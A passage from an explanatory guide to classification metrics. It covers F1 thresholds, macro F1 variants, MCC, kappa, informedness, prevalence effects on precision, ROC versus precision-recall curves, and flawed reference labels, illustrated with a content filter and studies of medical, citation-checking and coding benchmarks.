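If the best F1 that filter A can reach is 0.80, its threshold should be half that, 0.40. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, and it is lower for an imperfect classifier. Tuning a new system's threshold for F1 while leaving the older system's at the customary 0.5 therefore tends to favour the new system, even if the two models are equally good.

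Tuning both systems removes that unfairness but gives them different thresholds. A weaker filter whose best F1 is 0.40 gets a threshold of 0.20, so it flags even messages that are four times as likely to be harmless as harmful. Filter A would not flag those messages. A moderator who has decided how bad each kind of error is would want the same threshold for both filters.

The threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 is worth flagging if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same case is not worth flagging.

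If a classifier has learned nothing and gives every case the same score, flagging every case maximises its expected F1. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853 subject headings, setting each heading's threshold to maximise the average F1 over headings. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so its threshold fell to about 0.0002. The program assigned several rare headings, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

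In practice, developers usually choose the threshold by trying many values on labelled cases, which can lead to the opposite error of flagging too few cases. If the highest-scoring case happens to be positive, flagging only that case can give a higher F1 than flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues' formula implies that, for a useless classifier at 1% prevalence, this can happen with fewer than about 9,900 labelled cases.

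### Macro, micro and weighted F1

The F1 scores so far have been for one label. Filter A also has an F1 of 17,600/18,000, or 0.978, for "harmless", and F1 can be computed across both labels in several ways. Macro F1 is the plain average over labels, here 0.889. Weighted F1 weights each label by its number of cases, which gives 0.960. Micro F1 pools the counts for all labels before applying the formula. When every case has exactly one true label and gets exactly one answer, micro F1 equals accuracy, which is also 0.960 for filter A. A paper could therefore correctly report 0.80, 0.889 or 0.960 as filter A's "F1".

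The name "macro F1" is ambiguous. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found two formulas in use. One averages the F1 scores of the labels. The other averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For filter A both give 0.889. For filter B the first gives 0.887 and the second 0.894, so A scores higher by the first formula and B by the second.

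The gap can be much larger, and Opitz cites a proof from his earlier work with Burst that it can reach 0.5. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is harmful and a filter flags it, along with all but one of the harmless messages. The harmful label has perfect recall and almost no precision, and the reverse is true of the harmless label. Both labels have an F1 of 0.0002, so the first formula gives 0.0002. Average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, so the second gives about 0.5. A team in a 2023 competition on detecting the human values behind arguments reported that it had trained its system without knowing that the organisers were using the second formula.

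Macro F1 can reward improvement on rare labels more than on common ones, even though authors often choose it to make every label count equally. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, whose prevalences are 0.5 and 0.1. Predicting both labels for every example gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for a macro F1 of 0.42. Perfecting the common label raises this to 0.59, while perfecting the rare one raises it to 0.84. The rare label has more room for improvement, so a developer who wants a better macro F1 has more reason to work on that one.

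Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, object that under macro F1 the value of a prediction for one patient depends on all the other patients in the test set. They ranked 597 image classifiers by the simulated cost of the tests needed to reach the right diagnosis, and checked how closely other measures reproduced that ranking. Macro F1 had a rank correlation with it of 0.74 on skin images and 0.88 on retinal scans, about the same as accuracy, which had 0.77 and 0.87.

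### Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares a classifier's accuracy with the agreement expected by chance. Filter A and the annotators each mark 10% of messages as harmful. If they did so independently, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of messages. Kappa is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the filter achieves. Its accuracy is 0.96, so its kappa is (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.778.

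The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary statistical correlation between the filter's answers and the reference labels, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In terms of the four counts it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

For filter A this is 7,000,000/9,000,000, which is again 0.778. Informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus one, is 0.778 as well. All three agree because filter A flags exactly as many messages as are harmful. Filter B does not, and the measures separate:

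| Summary | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1 over both labels) | 0.960 | 0.953 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.960 | 0.956 |
| Macro F1, average of the labels' F1 scores | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Macro F1, from average precision and recall | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| F1 for "harmful" | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.778 | 0.774 |
| MCC | 0.778 | 0.786 |
| Informedness | 0.778 | 0.903 |

Kappa and MCC are closely related, but here they rank the two filters in opposite orders. The filters' scores differ only slightly except on informedness. Informedness is twice balanced accuracy minus one, so it trades off catches against false alarms at the same rate as balanced accuracy, and at that rate B's 150 extra catches far outweigh its 225 extra false alarms.

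### Opitz's five properties

Opitz compared these measures by asking which of five properties each one has. A measure is monotonic if a further correct answer never lowers it and a further error never raises it. It is class-sensitive if its value can depend on which label a correct answer or an error belongs to. It is decomposable if it is an unweighted average of separate scores for each label. It is prevalence-invariant if it stays the same when one label becomes more common and the classifier's error rates for each label do not change. It is chance-corrected if no classifier that guesses at random can score above a known ceiling, which depends at most on the number of labels.

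| Measure | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro F1, average of F1 scores | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro F1, from average precision and recall | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa and MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes |

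Accuracy and weighted F1 do worst, with one property each, and Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Kappa and MCC lack monotonicity, but this is less serious than it looks. With two labels, an extra error can raise either score only when that score is already below zero, and few people publish such classifiers. For example, a classifier that gets one harmful and one harmless message wrong has a kappa of −1, which rises to −0.8 if it then misses another harmful message.

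Macro recall has all five properties, but it can still hide a low recall on one label. Opitz recomputed the results of a 2017 contest at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organisers ranked the systems by macro recall, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. One of these winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three labels. The fifth-place system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and the highest accuracy of the top eight. Someone who did not know what mix of tweets to expect might reasonably have chosen the fifth-place system.

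Hardly any two measures ranked all 37 systems identically, apart from those that are mathematically equivalent. The choice of measure may also have affected how often the researchers were cited. When Opitz checked, the two winners had 555 and 271 citations, and none of the next six had more than 30. Opitz treats the effect of rank as speculation, since citations are a crude measure and the papers differ in other ways.

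### The dispute over the best summary

Chicco and Jurman compared F1, accuracy and MCC in 2020 and concluded, as quoted by Opitz, that "MCC should be preferred (...) by all scientific communities". *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) also uses MCC as its main measure, because it draws on all four confusion-matrix counts and so covers safe compounds as well as toxic ones. This is a good argument against F1 wherever negative cases matter, and MCC would not reward a rule that flags everything.

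The same benchmark also claims that MCC balances the two types of error regardless of prevalence, which is too strong. If filter A keeps its recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.978 on a service where only 1% of messages are harmful, its MCC falls from 0.778 to 0.454. Opitz adds that MCC is harder to interpret than kappa and tends to favour classifiers that assign labels unevenly, whatever the true distribution.

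Powers argues for informedness, which does not change with prevalence. He explains it with a bookmaker who pays fair odds on the label of each message, where every bet is one coin. A correct bet on "harmful" returns 10 coins, because one message in ten is harmful, and a correct bet on "harmless" returns 1.11. Blind guessing breaks even in the long run. Betting on filter A's answers returns 17,778 coins for 10,000 staked, a profit of 0.778 per coin, which is the filter's informedness. The always-"unsafe" rule on R-Judge and the always-"noun" program both break even, so they have zero informedness. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for language models that grade other models' output, since balanced accuracy and informedness always rank systems in the same order.

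However, the stability Powers values can mislead a buyer. Hand, Christen and Ziyad describe a fraud detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity, so its informedness is 0.98. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate. Informedness describes how well the detector separates the two groups, but the investigators who work through the flagged transactions need to know what share of them are fraudulent.

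Some people defend F1 on similar grounds. In a document search, the number of irrelevant documents that the engine correctly leaves out can be enormous, and Hand, Christen and Ziyad think it should not affect the score. Powers concedes in his 2015 paper that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class, but he objects to its use everywhere else. R-Judge supports his objection, because labelling a safe record unsafe is also an error that matters there.

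Opitz does not recommend a single best measure. He advises authors to print the formula, explain why it fits the expected application, report complementary measures such as accuracy and macro recall together, and accept several "best" systems when no single measure has a strong case. His survey of recent competitions found that few organisers explain their choice in this way. Hand, Christen and Ziyad also want the aim to determine the measure, but they warn that using several measures may not produce a ranking, because one system can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

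Lipton and colleagues accept that a contest sometimes needs one number to award a prize. Piérard and colleagues add that a benchmark's organiser often does not know what readers will use the systems for, and so cannot choose the weights for them. Printing the four confusion-matrix counts next to the ranking partly solves this, because each reader can then compute a measure that weights false alarms appropriately for their own use.

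## How precision changes with the share of positive cases

Precision and F1 depend on the share of positive cases in the test set, so a reader whose cases have a different share cannot assume the same values. People judged 10% of filter A's test messages harmful. On a service where only 1% are harmful, a much larger proportion of the filter's flags would be false alarms, even if it flagged the same proportions of harmful and harmless messages as in the test.

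To see why, take N messages with prevalence p. A filter with recall r correctly flags r × p × N messages. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f × (1 − p) × N harmless ones. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Prevalence is the probability that a message is harmful before the filter has looked at it, and precision is the probability once the filter has flagged it. The rule is easier to apply in terms of odds:

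precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × p / (1 − p).

The ratio r/f, which medicine calls the positive likelihood ratio, is 36 for filter A. At 10% prevalence the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by 36, which gives 4 to 1, or a precision of 0.80. At 1% the odds start at 1 to 99, and 36 to 99 is a precision of only 0.27. In counts, for 10,000 messages:

| | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
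|---|---|---|
| TP | 800 | 80 |
| FN | 200 | 20 |
| FP | 200 | 220 |
| TN | 8,800 | 9,680 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The filter handles both harmful and harmless messages as well as before. Its precision fell because there are 900 fewer harmful messages to catch and 900 more harmless ones to flag by mistake. To get back to a precision of 0.80 with the same recall, it would have to raise only 20 false alarms instead of 220.

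Prevalence can also change which filter has the higher F1. Filters A and B tie only at 10% prevalence. A is ahead when 1% of messages are harmful, with 0.40 against 0.29, and B is ahead when half are harmful, with 0.95 against 0.88. A has the higher precision at every prevalence, because which filter is more precise depends only on r/f, which is 36 for A and about 20 for B.

### One detector on three sets of days

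Few developers can observe this effect directly, because they rarely have correct labels for the cases on which they finally use a system. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a setting where they did. Their detector scans the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index and takes a sharp two-minute move as a sign of a major economic announcement. Official calendars list the real announcements, so they could check every detection. They ran the same detector on three pools of candidate times:

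| Pool | Candidates | Prevalence | Detections | Real announcements among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 200 | 0.82 | 122 | 111 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 0.105 | 596 | 109 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Huang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.183 on the third pool, where a developer who averaged the detector's precisions on the first two would expect 0.955. Bayes' rule gives 0.177, using the third pool's own prevalence and recall and a false positive rate of 0.361.

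That false positive rate is terrible, and it came from a programming mistake. The detector compared a two-minute price move with the typical size of a one-second move, so it fired in more than a third of ordinary periods. The Federal Reserve pool could not have revealed this, because every candidate in it was a real announcement and even a detector that accepted everything would have had a precision of 1.00. On the first Fridays, accepting everything would have had a precision of 0.82. The detector's precision was 0.91, but it accepted 11 of the 36 Fridays without a jobs report. Calculating the false positive rate there would have given a developer a warning, though one based on very few cases.

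In Huang and colleagues' counts, the false positive rate was fairly steady, at about 0.31 on the Fridays and 0.35 on the business days, but recall fell from 0.90 in the first pool to about two thirds in the others. This only partly supports their claim that recall and the false positive rate carry over from pool to pool while precision does not. Their predicted precision of 0.177 therefore uses a recall that could be known only by labelling the third pool. With the Federal Reserve pool's recall, Bayes' rule gives 0.23, which is still far closer to the true precision than 0.955.

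### Citation checkers at realistic prevalence

Some conferences now automatically screen submissions for references invented by language models. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested these screening programs in *HALLMARK*. Fabricated or wrong entries make up 54% of their main test set of 1,119 bibliography entries, but they consider a share of 1% to 5% realistic for actual submissions.

The table gives their results for four language models used as checkers. The last column follows from the same recall and false positive rate.

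| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the benchmark | Precision at 5% | Precision at 2% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.890 | 0.236 | 0.107 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.766 | 0.097 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.727 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.627 | 0.334 | 0.163 | 0.24 |

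Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated. Opus 4.7 would catch 18 of them and also flag about 151 real ones. If only 1% of references were fabricated, its precision would be 0.056. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 of the four on the benchmark, below the 0.70 that a program would get by flagging every entry, but it has the highest F1 of the four when 2% of references are fabricated. Its precision at that share is 0.163, the best among the 13 checkers developed independently of the benchmark.

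The share of references that are fabricated may be even lower than 1%. An audit cited by Kim and colleagues found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 (about 1.1%). Since a paper usually has dozens of references, the share of references that are fabricated must be much lower than that, unless the audit missed many. If it were 0.5%, Opus 4.7's precision would be 0.029.

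These figures are based on fixed error rates, but Kim and colleagues found that error rates change. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 0.411 to 0.759 on references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data. It apparently classified unfamiliar papers as invented. In a smaller experiment, rewording the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7 had a false positive rate of 0.072 on the main test set in May 2026 and 0.154 on the same entries in September. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in the online services they used to access the models.

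### When recall and specificity change too

Precision changes with prevalence, so people often advise authors to report recall and specificity, which they expect to transfer to new settings. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls these two measures "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but adds that study design and population can sometimes change them.

Recall and the false positive rate are stable if the cases within each class stay the same and only the proportions of the classes change. Recall is an average over the harmful messages, so it depends on which harmful messages people send. Suppose 700 of filter A's 1,000 harmful messages are open insults, of which it catches 95%, and 300 are veiled threats, of which it catches 45%. It catches 800 in total, so its recall is 0.80. On a service with 300 open insults and 700 veiled threats, the same filter catches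 600, and its recall is 0.60.

The false positive rate can change in the same way. Suppose 500 of the 9,000 harmless messages contain friendly swearing, and filter A wrongly flags 150 of these and 50 of the other 8,500. On a gaming forum where 30% of harmless messages contain friendly swearing, the filter's false positive rate would be 0.094 instead of 0.022. If the forum also had more veiled threats, as above, the filter's precision would be 0.41 even if the prevalence were still 10%. Applying Bayes' rule with the old error rates would still give 0.80, because the prevalence had not changed.

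Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. It is especially likely when a disease is a matter of degree, because a clinic where more people have the disease may also see more severe cases, which are easier to detect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. It also describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure up to 140 and 3.8 in people above that. At 10% prevalence in both groups, the test's precision would be 65% in the first group and 30% in the second.

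Recent validations of medical AI show shifts of this kind at a fixed threshold. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (2025) tested a model on biopsies from the laboratory that had supplied its training data (SUH) and from two outside laboratories (SFR and SCH), each with its own scanner:

| | SUH | SFR | SCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 234 | 112 | 164 |
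| Share with cancer | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.899 |
| Specificity | 0.930 | 0.955 | 0.831 |
| Precision | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.890 |

The model wrongly flagged 17% of the cancer-free biopsies at SCH and 7% at SUH. Precision was nearly the same at both sites because cancer was more common at SCH, which offset the extra false alarms. At SUH's prevalence, SCH's precision would have been about 0.81. A reader who looked only at precision would therefore have missed the higher false-alarm rate, and one who relied on SUH's specificity would have expected too few false alarms at SCH. The model flagged 11 of only 65 cancer-free biopsies at SCH, so chance may account for part of the difference in rates.

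*Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* (2026), a review of models that look for high blood pressure in the lungs, reports a larger shift. One model's sensitivity rose from 81.0% to 93.9% on outside data, while its specificity fell from 79.6% to 58.7%. The model apparently gave higher scores to the outside patients, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Another model in the review hardly changed, with a sensitivity of 76.6% internally and 78.9% externally, and a specificity of 74.5% internally and 73.7% externally.

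Results can depend on the equipment as well as the patients. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) used one threshold for a program reading breast X-rays from several manufacturers' machines. The program flagged 5.0% of cases from Philips machines and 23.5% from Siemens machines. It would have missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 12 of the 16 were on Philips images.

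Reporting recall and specificity is still better than reporting precision alone, because a reader can combine them with a different prevalence to estimate precision there. This assumes that recall and specificity stay the same in the new setting, which needs testing on labelled cases from that setting. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) similarly calls for systems meant to stop fraud by faked voices and faces to be tested on the actual kinds of call and software involved, with precision reported for a stated rate of attacks.

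### ROC and precision-recall curves

Every number so far was calculated at a single threshold. To describe a model at all thresholds, researchers usually draw one of two curves. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A model that scores cases at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

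Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves mislead readers when positive cases are rare. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive cases, with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. The ROC curve was the same both times. At one point on it, the classifier found 500 of the positives in both datasets, but with 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Precision fell from about 0.76 to about 0.24, and only the precision-recall curve showed the drop.

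They also compared programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. Their second data set had 111 such genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106 against 0.054 for RNAmicro. MiRFinder was probably the better choice for a biologist who can test only the top few candidates in the laboratory, though often nine in ten of its suggestions would be wrong.

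Many researchers took from such results the rule that AUPRC is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the rule. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn, and note the false positive rate at that threshold and the share of all cases flagged. Then

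AUROC = 1 − average(false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average(false positive rate / share flagged).

AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC divides each one's weight by the share of cases flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC more than one further down. The prevalence p appears in the formula, but on a given test set it is the same for every model.

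A model ranks ten messages by how likely they are to be harmful, and the two harmful ones come second and tenth. Moving either one up a place raises AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.35 to 0.60 if the second message moves to first, but only to 0.36 if the tenth moves to ninth. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount wherever they are, but improves AUPRC more when they are nearer the top of the ranking.

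Whether the extra weight at the top is desirable depends on the task. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives cost a lot. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where the worst errors are low-scoring cancers, and for comparing models whose eventual use is unknown. Cancers and promising molecules are both rare, so the rarity of positives alone doesn't determine which metric to use.

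They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favor groups with more positive cases. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly picked the version of a model with the best AUPRC. The model improved for the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it got worse for the other group. Picking by AUROC improved the model for both groups. On four real data sets the effect was weaker, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

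McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated the rule. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only papers that never made the claim. The paper most often miscited had recommended the precision-recall curve but made no such claim about the area under it.

That distinction resolves much of the dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier's strongest evidence concerns what a reader can see at a particular point on the curve, while McDermott and colleagues' proofs concern choosing models by the area under it, so both can be right. Still, AUROC gives full weight to thresholds that no one would use, such as one that flags 30% of all messages on a platform where 1% are harmful.

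Medical statisticians mostly favor AUROC over AUPRC. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, guidance from a working group of the STRATOS initiative, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when a disease is rare. They object that AUPRC mixes how well a model separates the sick from the healthy with how common the disease is, and that it has no clear interpretation. They also say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whatever the prevalence.

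Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, distrusts the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves for very rare events, such as defaults on good loans. He argues that AUROC approaches 1 and stops distinguishing between models. Rarity alone can't cause this, because AUROC doesn't change when only the prevalence does. His stronger argument is that as events become rarer, the threshold that maximises F1 or MCC drifts towards flagging everything or nothing. His own measure avoids this by fixing the trade-off between recall and false positives in advance, which makes sense if missing an event does more harm the rarer such events are.

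An ROC curve supports the claim that a model tends to score positive cases above negative ones. This claim holds at other prevalences as long as the cases within each class are similar. A precision-recall curve shows what share of the flagged cases are false alarms when a user catches, for example, 80% of positives at the test set's prevalence. If 54% of the test set is positive, as in the main HALLMARK set, the curve is weak evidence about a conference's submissions until somebody recalculates the precisions with Bayes' rule.

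Neither claim automatically extends to another site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled external tests of a widely used model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, compared with the vendor's reported 0.76 to 0.83, and chance explained almost none of the variation between results. An updated version did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so it separated patients with sepsis from others fairly well in all four systems. However, its positive predictive value (precision) was still low, and staff faced a heavy load of alerts.

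## Reference labels, test samples and leakage

Filter A's scores would be poor evidence at any prevalence if its annotators had made many mistakes, if the test had contained only a handful of harmful messages, or if information about those messages had reached the filter before the test. Precision, recall and F1 alone do not reveal any of these faults. The full confusion matrix shows how many harmful messages the test contained, but not whether labels were wrong or information had leaked.

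### Mistaken labels

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 messages really are harmful, and that a classifier gets all 10,000 right. The annotators are good but not perfect. They miss 50 of the harmful messages and mark 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones as harmful. An evaluator who compares the classifier with their labels gets this table:

| | Harmful by reference label | Harmless by reference label |
|---|---|---|
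| Flagged | 950 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,910 |

Precision is 0.95, recall is 950/1,040, or 0.913, and F1 is 0.93. The evaluator counts 140 errors, and the annotators made all of them.

The same annotator error rates, 5% and 1%, distort the scores far more when harmful messages are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 messages are harmful, the annotators miss 5 of them and wrongly mark 99 harmless ones. More than half of their "harmful" labels are then wrong, and a perfect classifier scored against these labels gets a recall of 0.49 and an F1 of 0.65.

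A flawed classifier can score higher than the perfect one. If the annotators who label the test set tend to mark friendly swearing as harmful, and the developers train a filter on labels from the same people, the filter can learn to make the same mistake and score higher because of it. In the first example, a filter could score above 0.93 only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

Expert annotators make mistakes too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day. Physicists supplied the reference answers, which serve the same purpose as a classifier's reference labels. On the first grading, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in the high eighties, in percent. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes an account by Suvrat Raju,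 one of the project's coordinators. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models defended their answers. The experts rechecked their own calculations and, in multiple instances, found subtle errors. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of 50 right. If its first score was 44 of 50, five of the six answers initially marked wrong were right.

In published benchmarks, many errors counted against a model come from defective questions, reference answers or grading programs. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks and traced each supposed error to the model, the question or reference answer, or the grading program. On the three benchmarks built from existing exercises and exams, the model was at fault in 4 of 152 supposed errors. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the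 reference answer, √6P/18.

A corrected score can rise mainly because the review dropped questions. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, the review cut the set from 202 questions to 116, and the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model had about 96 right answers before the review and 91 after, so nearly all of the rise came from dropping 86 questions, and it is only as trustworthy as the decision to drop them. CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, gives stronger evidence because the reviewers repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

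On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. Checking only the failures can raise a score but hardly ever lowers it. The problem is worse when a system's makers do the checking. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a filter for harmful requests to AI systems. The smaller version has an average F1 of 0.909 on seven benchmarks. Its makers concluded that most of the filter's apparent misses were labelling mistakes. They may be right, but checking the apparent misses would not find harmful requests that both the filter and the annotators missed.

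Suppose a filter flags only harmful messages and catches 920 of the 1,000. Its 80 misses include 30 of the 50 harmful messages that the annotators missed. An evaluator who rechecks every disagreement between the filter and the annotators finds the other 20 of those 50 and relabels them. This gives a recall of 920/970, or 0.95, when the true recall is 0.92. The remaining 30 are still counted as true negatives, because the filter and the annotators agree on them and the evaluator doesn't recheck them.

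This matters less for TheoPhysEval because its answers are numbers that are very hard to guess. When an expert and an agent independently arrive at the same long number, both are almost certainly right, whereas a filter and an annotator can easily make the same mistake on a yes-or-no question.

### Contested labels

A second look would settle the correct label in all the cases above, but often not for harmful messages, because careful people disagree about whether a joke is a threat. Evaluators usually take a majority vote. If five annotators split three to two, a filter that matches the majority label gets full credit even though two of the five think it is wrong.

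Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how consistently each annotator would judge the same comment if asked again. They treated the inconsistency as noise and compared a classifier's predictions with each person's remaining stable opinion. On comments labelled for toxicity, the AUROC was 0.73 by this measure, compared with 0.95 against the majority vote.

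Both figures describe the same predictions. The higher one is reasonable evidence if a service enforces a single policy and accepts the majority's reading of it, but the lower one is better evidence for a claim that users will agree with the filter's decisions.

### Labels for the wrong concept

Annotators can also agree perfectly on a label that doesn't capture the concept in the claim. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. However, health systems had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so Black patients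 were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. No metric calculated against the cost label could have revealed this disparity. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Tests of coding ability have a similar weakness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and must change the code. Its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, so passing the tests stands in for fixing the bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

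Many tests required details that the description did not mention. One set imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. Another checked for three repairs when the description asked for one. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest attempt could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Readers might have mistaken the slowdown in scores below 100% for a limit of the models.

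OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, which lowers scores, and others have tests so loose that incomplete fixes pass, which raises them.

That audit's own labels are also contested. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, while panels of five engineers counted 249. Neither list is obviously correct. With the engineers' list as the reference, the agents' F1 for "broken" is at most 0.89, which requires all 200 of their tasks to be on the engineers' list.

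### Too few positive cases

A recall of 0.80 can come from 800 of 1,000 harmful messages or from 40 of 50. The two look the same in a paper, but the second is much weaker evidence. A 95% confidence interval expresses the difference: if evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. A good formula for a proportion r measured on n cases is Wilson's:

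(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Wilson's 95% interval for recall is 0.67 to 0.89 when a filter catches 40 of the 50 messages it should catch, and 0.77 to 0.82 when it catches 800 of 1,000. The simpler textbook formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), is unreliable when recall r is near 0 or 1. If the filter caught all 50, the textbook interval would have no width, wrongly implying that its recall is known exactly, while Wilson's would run from 0.93 to 1.

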